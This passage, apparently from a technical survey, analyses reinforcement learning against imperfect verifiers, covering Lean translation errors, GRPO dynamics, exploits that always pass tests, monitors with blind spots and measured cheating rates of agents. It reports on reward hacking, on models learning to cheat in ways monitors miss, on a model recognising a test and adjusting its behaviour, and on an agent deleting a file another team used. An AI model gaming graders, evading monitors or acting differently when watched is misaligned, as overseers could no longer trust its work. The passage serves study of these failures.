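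Later work has mostly tried to improve the verifier. Yang et al. and *LeanPRM* both report that their trained verifiers help pick better proofs from several candidates. A critic can also help, as in the Arcadia debate experiments. A better verifier raises the limit on the system's performance but doesn't remove it as long as some wrong answers pass.

### Formal proof checkers and translation

Stroebl and colleagues exempt formal proof checkers from this limit. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, so a prover can try a million wrong proofs and none will pass. If the prover finds a correct proof, Lean accepts it. Lean is like the fixed verifier for common divisors, but it works for nearly all of mathematics.

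Lean checks formal statements, but questions are usually asked in ordinary language, so somebody, often a language model, has to translate them. Suppose a question is about a number $x$ strictly between 0 and 1, and the translator declares $x$ to be an integer. No such integer exists, so any conclusion about $x$ follows, including false ones. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would not answer the original question. A stronger prover makes this problem worse because it is more likely to find the contradiction and use it.

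Such errors are common. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in miniF2F, a benchmark for theorem-proving models. Many statements were also easier than the original problems.

*LeanSide* (2026) measured translation errors in a system that checks students' written proofs step by step. Experts found that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (1.7%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). Most of the errors came from the translation into Lean. Soundness depends on the error rate for incorrect steps, which is much higher than the 3.5% average over all steps.

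In 12 of these cases, the translator had repaired the student's mistake. For instance, if a student forgets to transpose a matrix, the dimensions don't match and Lean rejects the statement as badly formed. The system is instructed to preserve the student's meaning, but it revises its translation until Lean accepts it, which removes the error. This is the same problem as with resampling, because the check that ends the revisions tests whether the statement is well formed, not whether it matches what the student wrote.

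If all 12 repaired steps then passed, the system would accept about 10% of wrong steps even if Lean made no errors. These students weren't trying to fool the system, but a prover that learned which mistakes the translator repairs could get more wrong steps accepted.

Translations are also hard to check automatically. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) explains that checking only whether the Lean code compiles lets through proofs of the wrong statement, while requiring the statement to be provably equivalent to a reference can reject correct translations that are worded differently. Mathematicians who know Lean can judge reliably, but there aren't enough of them for large evaluations. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) therefore uses Lean wherever an exact check is possible and leaves only the question of meaning to model judges and human reviewers.

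Software engineers have long had the same difficulty. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof of correctness, whose developers had to revise the specification many times before it described what they wanted. Checking a specification is still usually much less work than checking a proof. A theorem may take a few lines to state in Lean and thousands to prove, and a person only has to read the statement and the definitions it uses.

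## Reinforcement learning against an imperfect verifier

Reinforcement learning trains the model to write more of whatever the verifier accepted, so a wrong answer that passes reliably becomes more common. A developer who instead samples answers until the verifier accepts one leaves the model unchanged.

### Training on verdicts

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check, such as running unit tests on a program. One widely used algorithm is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). Each update has four steps:

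1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, for example eight.
2. The verifier scores each answer 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. It adjusts the model to make answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

If two of the eight answers pass, each has an advantage of 1.73, and each of the other six has −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that problem.

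### Why the sign of J matters

Let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, and let the verifier have false positive rate $a$, false negative rate $b$ and discrimination index $J=1-a-b$. The overall pass rate is

$$q=(1-b)(1-p)+ap=(1-b)-Jp,$$

and the scores have standard deviation $\sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The average advantages are therefore

$$A_{\text{right}}=\frac{(1-b)-q}{\sigma}=\frac{Jp}{\sigma},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{a-q}{\sigma}=-\frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma}.$$

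The difference between them is $J/\sigma$. Rad and colleagues average out the randomness of sampling and find that, with learning rate $\eta$, the share of wrong answers changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2.$$

One factor of $p(1-p)$ arises because the model learns only by comparing right answers with wrong ones, so it needs both. The other arises because the model converts internal scores into probabilities, and a probability close to 0 or 1 barely changes when the scores change.

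Everything on the right-hand side except $J$ is positive. If $J$ is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero, however noisy the verifier. If $J$ is zero, the share drifts at random, and if $J$ is negative, it grows towards one. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate", because noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

The slowdown can be larger than $J$ suggests. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as many steps at $J=0.5$ as with a perfect verifier. But by their equation, training with a 5% false positive rate and a 10% false negative rate ($J=0.85$) takes 2.2 times as long as with a perfect verifier to bring the share of wrong answers from 50% to 1%, and 5.8 times as long to reach 0.1%. With a perfect verifier, $\sigma$ shrinks as mistakes become rare, so dividing by it magnifies the effect of the few that remain.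 This magnification is lost when the verifier keeps rejecting right answers at random, because those rejections prevent $\sigma$ from shrinking.

Verifier noise also changes where training ends up if the developer penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, as many do. The model then settles where the penalty balances the reward. For example, a model that starts with half its answers wrong might end with 7% wrong when trained with a perfect verifier. With the same penalty and a verifier that accepts 25% of wrong answers and rejects 25% of correct ones, it would end with 18% wrong.

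### The experiment with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran unit tests on each program and then flipped the result with chosen probabilities. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt. The table shows the averages of five runs after 1,410 updates.

| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
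|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

In every row, learning moves in the direction the theory predicts. The runs were too short to test whether noisy training eventually catches up, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

The two rows with $J=0.3$ show that false positives did more harm than false negatives. The start of training explains this better than the late-training rates to which Rad and colleagues link it. By those rates, the verifier that never rejects a right answer should have done better, but it did worse. At the start, 87% of answers are wrong and this verifier accepts 70% of them, so its scores vary far more than the other verifier's. This makes $\sigma$ larger, and the formula gives a learning speed less than half that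 of the other verifier.

The last row is harder to explain. By the formula, its model should have lost accuracy less than a third as fast as the second $J=0.3$ model gained it, but it lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer answers that exceeded the length limit. Answers over the limit automatically scored zero, which would have lowered $J$ further.

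### A wrong answer that always passes

The derivation assumes that the verifier accepts every kind of wrong answer at the same rate. Random flips guarantee this in the experiment, but ordinary unit tests don't. For example, a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs will pass every time.

Suppose right answers pass 90% of the time and wrong answers pass 5% of the time, except for one kind of wrong answer, the exploit, which always passes. The exploit initially makes up 1% of wrong answers, so the average false positive rate is $0.99\times0.05+0.01\times1=0.0595$ and $J$ is about 0.84. The threshold result implies that the wrong answers should die out.

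Rad and colleagues also describe a version of the dynamics in which each update limits how far the model moves from its current behaviour. If answer type $i$ has share $p_i$ and pass rate $r_i$, then

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\,p_i\,(r_i-\bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average pass rate. Biologists use the same equation, called the replicator equation, for natural selection. If one unit of time is $\sigma/\eta$ updates, each share grows in proportion to $e^{r_i t}$ before rescaling so that the shares sum to one. Half the answers are right at the start:

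| Time | Right | Ordinary wrong | Exploit | Pass rate | $J$ on current answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.5% | 0.5% | 48% | 0.84 |
| 2 | 83.8% | 15.2% | 1.0% | 77% | 0.79 |
| 7 | 97.8% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 90% | 0.01 |
| 20 | 93.1% | 0.0% | 6.9% | 91% | −0.10 |
| 46 | 50.1% | 0.0% | 49.9% | 95% | −0.10 |
| 90 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 99.9% | −0.10 |

Training first removes the ordinary mistakes, which makes the model much better. The exploit then makes up most of the remaining wrong answers, so the false positive rate rises to 100% even though the verifier never changes. $J$ therefore falls from positive to negative, and accuracy peaks exactly when it reaches zero.

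Rad and colleagues allow the error rates to vary over time and say that their equation gives the direction of learning at each moment. That is still true in this version of the dynamics. But in their appendix they still assume that all wrong answers have the same pass rate at any moment, which rules out the exploit. The end point is guaranteed only if $J$ stays positive, and training can make it negative.

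They advise developers to estimate $J$ early in training. In this example, an early estimate would be 0.84, which would give no warning of the problem. Later estimates would reveal it but require more checking, because wrong answers become rare. At time 7, a person would have to check about 4,500 answers to find 100 wrong ones.

### How long the takeover takes

The exploit overtakes right answers only because the verifier rejects some of them. The ratio of its share to theirs grows in proportion to $e^{bt}$, where $b$ is the false negative rate. With $b=0.1$ and a starting ratio of 1%, the shares become equal after $\ln(100)/0.1\approx46$ units of time. If the verifier rejected only 1% of right answers, this would take about 460 units, and if it rejected none, the ratio would stay at 1%. Reducing false negatives therefore protects against an exploit, even though the exploit is a false positive.

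Without the limit on each update, the exploit still overtakes right answers, but far more slowly. In Rad and colleagues' equation for plain GRPO, it becomes as common as right answers after about 140,000 units, while ordinary mistakes fall to 1% of answers after about 64. The exploit spreads slowly because the model seldom samples a rare answer, and training barely changes that answer's probability even when the model does sample it. While training removes the ordinary mistakes, right answers gain most of the probability and the exploit becomes even rarer.

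The exploit's initial rarity also matters much more in the second version. If the exploit starts ten times rarer, the takeover needs only 23 more units in the first version but about 100 times as long in the second.

Neither version is a realistic estimate for a language model. Both treat each problem separately, whereas a model uses the same parameters for all of them. If a trick such as detecting the tests works on thousands of problems, each success can make the model more likely to use it on the others. Chance also matters, because an exploit that makes up 0.5% of answers appears in only about one in 25 groups of eight answers.

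An exploit that the model never tries has a share of zero, and its share stays at zero in both versions. Rad and colleagues make the same point about right answers, which training can't reinforce if the model never produces them.

### Reward overoptimisation

From time 7 onwards in the table, the pass rate rises while accuracy falls. Researchers call this *reward overoptimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), with a large reward model standing in for human judgement and smaller ones trained to imitate it. As they optimised against a smaller model, its score kept rising while the large model's score rose and then fell. When they simply picked the best of $n$ answers, the large model's score followed

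$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. Larger reward models and more training data for them delayed the decline.

In the debate experiments, Alice's reward likewise kept rising after her accuracy peaked when she trained against a language-model judge without Bob.

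A penalty for moving away from the original model can limit an exploit in much the same way as stopping training early. If the developer maximises the average pass rate minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence, the best mix of answers in the example is the one the replicator equation reaches at time $1/\lambda$. The share of right answers is 97% with $\lambda=0.1$ but only 40% with $\lambda=0.02$. The developer needs some trusted labels to choose $\lambda$, just as she would to choose when to stop.

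### Correcting the reward

A developer who knows the error rates could adapt the surrogate correction for recorded outcomes and replace each score $r$ with

$$\tilde r=\frac{r-a}{J}.$$

On average, right answers then earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) study such corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

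Under GRPO, this correction has no effect when $J$ is positive. GRPO already subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels any constant the correction subtracts and any positive number it divides by. Estimating separate rates for each problem doesn't help, because each group contains answers to only one problem. The correction reverses the direction of learning when $J$ is negative. It also changes the size of updates in variants of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation.

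The correction can't remove the exploit either. With the average rates from the start of the example, the corrected reward is 1.00 for right answers, −0.01 for ordinary wrong answers and 1.12 for the exploit. The order is the same as before the correction, so the exploit still earns the highest reward.

Re-estimating the rates during training can make matters worse. At time 20, the current $J$ is −0.10, so the correction reverses the verdicts. This penalises the exploit, but ordinary wrong answers now score highest, because the verifier rejects 95% of them and only 10% of right answers. Ordinary wrong answers have almost disappeared by then, but they would become more common again.

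A useful correction has to distinguish between answers to the same problem. If an audit showed that programs containing the test inputs were usually wrong, the developer could give those programs their own false positive rate. But she would need to recognise them automatically, which in effect means building a better verifier.

### Monitors with blind spots

A developer can also have a second model or a keyword detector look for cheating and penalise whatever it flags. This only works if the monitor has no blind spots of its own. Suppose two versions of an exploit always pass the tests, and the monitor catches the first 95% of the time and the second 5% of the time. If a flagged answer scores zero, the two versions score 0.05 and 0.95 on average. Right answers score at most 0.90, so the second version still scores higher.

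Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor that works well at the start of training may miss most of the cheating later. The accompanying paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), tests monitors with systematic errors on models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Penalising flagged answers taught models to cheat in ways the monitor didn't detect. Discarding flagged answers didn't prevent cheating either.

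Their alternative, GRAFT, keeps the monitor out of the reward. The model learns from flagged answers only through an adapter, an extra set of parameters that the developer removes after training. This reduced or stopped the cheating, including kinds the monitor couldn't detect, while the model kept its improvement on the intended task. In another test, Qwen3-32B learned from a stronger model's work that included cheating, without learning to cheat.

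The method probably works on undetected cheating because the adapter learns it along with similar cheating that the monitor flags. An exploit with little in common with anything flagged might still end up in the main parameters. Hu and colleagues caution that they have tested only small models and simple monitors.

### What else spreads during training

Training can also spread habits that nobody rewards directly. Let $s$ be any measurable trait of an answer and $A$ the answer's advantage. The replicator equation implies

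$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[s]=\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}(s,A),$$

so a trait becomes more common if answers that have it score above average. This is a form of the *Price equation* from evolutionary biology. If $s$ is 1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones, the covariance is $-Jp(1-p)/\sigma$, which gives the $J$ threshold as a special case.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) checks this with a small simulated model trained by GRPO. The reward depended on a hidden measure of quality, and the traits were only correlated with that measure. Positively correlated traits spread, and negatively correlated ones declined. The paper then applies the equation to small language models.

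The trait of *reward-seeking* could spread this way. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader will accept and aims for that. It scores as well as an honest model where the grader is accurate, and higher where the grader is wrong. In the example, it could use the exploit every time and earn 1.00, while a model that always answers correctly earns 0.90.

Training on many kinds of task may favour reward-seeking over any single exploit. Suppose a model trains equally on 100 kinds of task, each with a different exploit. Training reinforces each exploit in only 1% of updates, but can reinforce the habit of looking for exploits in all of them. In a toy model, *Physics of RL* finds that enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. The starting point still matters, because training tends to strengthen whichever successful strategy the model tries first, as *toy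 models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* shows.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training set-ups.

### Evidence of reward-seeking

A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers want are hard to tell apart because they behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader and its developers. They train one copy of the model on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents implying the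 reverse. If the copies then behave differently, the model's behaviour depends on these beliefs, and the direction of the difference shows whether it follows the grader or the leadership.

They avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognise this as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote its code the way users wanted. Such recognition may also be relevant to Yamin and colleagues' finding that announcing a scoring rule hardly changed GPT-5's answers.

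Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one coding test, the model had promised to be honest but could finish the task only by breaking its promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards completion | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
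|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the late version's sensitivity to preferences grew mainly when one of the two parties was the grader. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, its sensitivity changed comparatively little or not at all. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to graders' preferences in particular, rather than just better at absorbing the documents, though the trend varied between evaluations.

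Reading either set of documents made the early version keep its promise more often than before, probably by drawing attention to honesty. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either copy's rate alone.

Training a model to cheat made its behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to exploit tests. Those beliefs shifted the original model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points and the trained version's by 86.

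The earlier theorems assume an agent that seeks a higher score, and these results suggest that training can produce one. This makes the theorems more applicable when the grader is accurate. When the grader is inaccurate, such an agent may work out an exploit it has never tried. Rad and colleagues' model rules this out, because an exploit with a share of zero can never appear in it.

### How often current models cheat

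Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary agent tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

These rates include more than tampering with the scorer. Gray Swan also counts reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should respect, so the rates aren't a direct measure of reward-seeking. Faisal describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. The agent could have done this out of carelessness rather than to satisfy a grader.

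Cheating rates vary widely even within one company. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released six days before Neon, cheated in 18.6% of runs. Reinforcement learning is an important part of training frontier models, and some of these models rarely cheat, so it evidently doesn't have to produce high cheating rates. The test can't show whether the models with low rates had better verifiers, different tasks or extra training against cheating.
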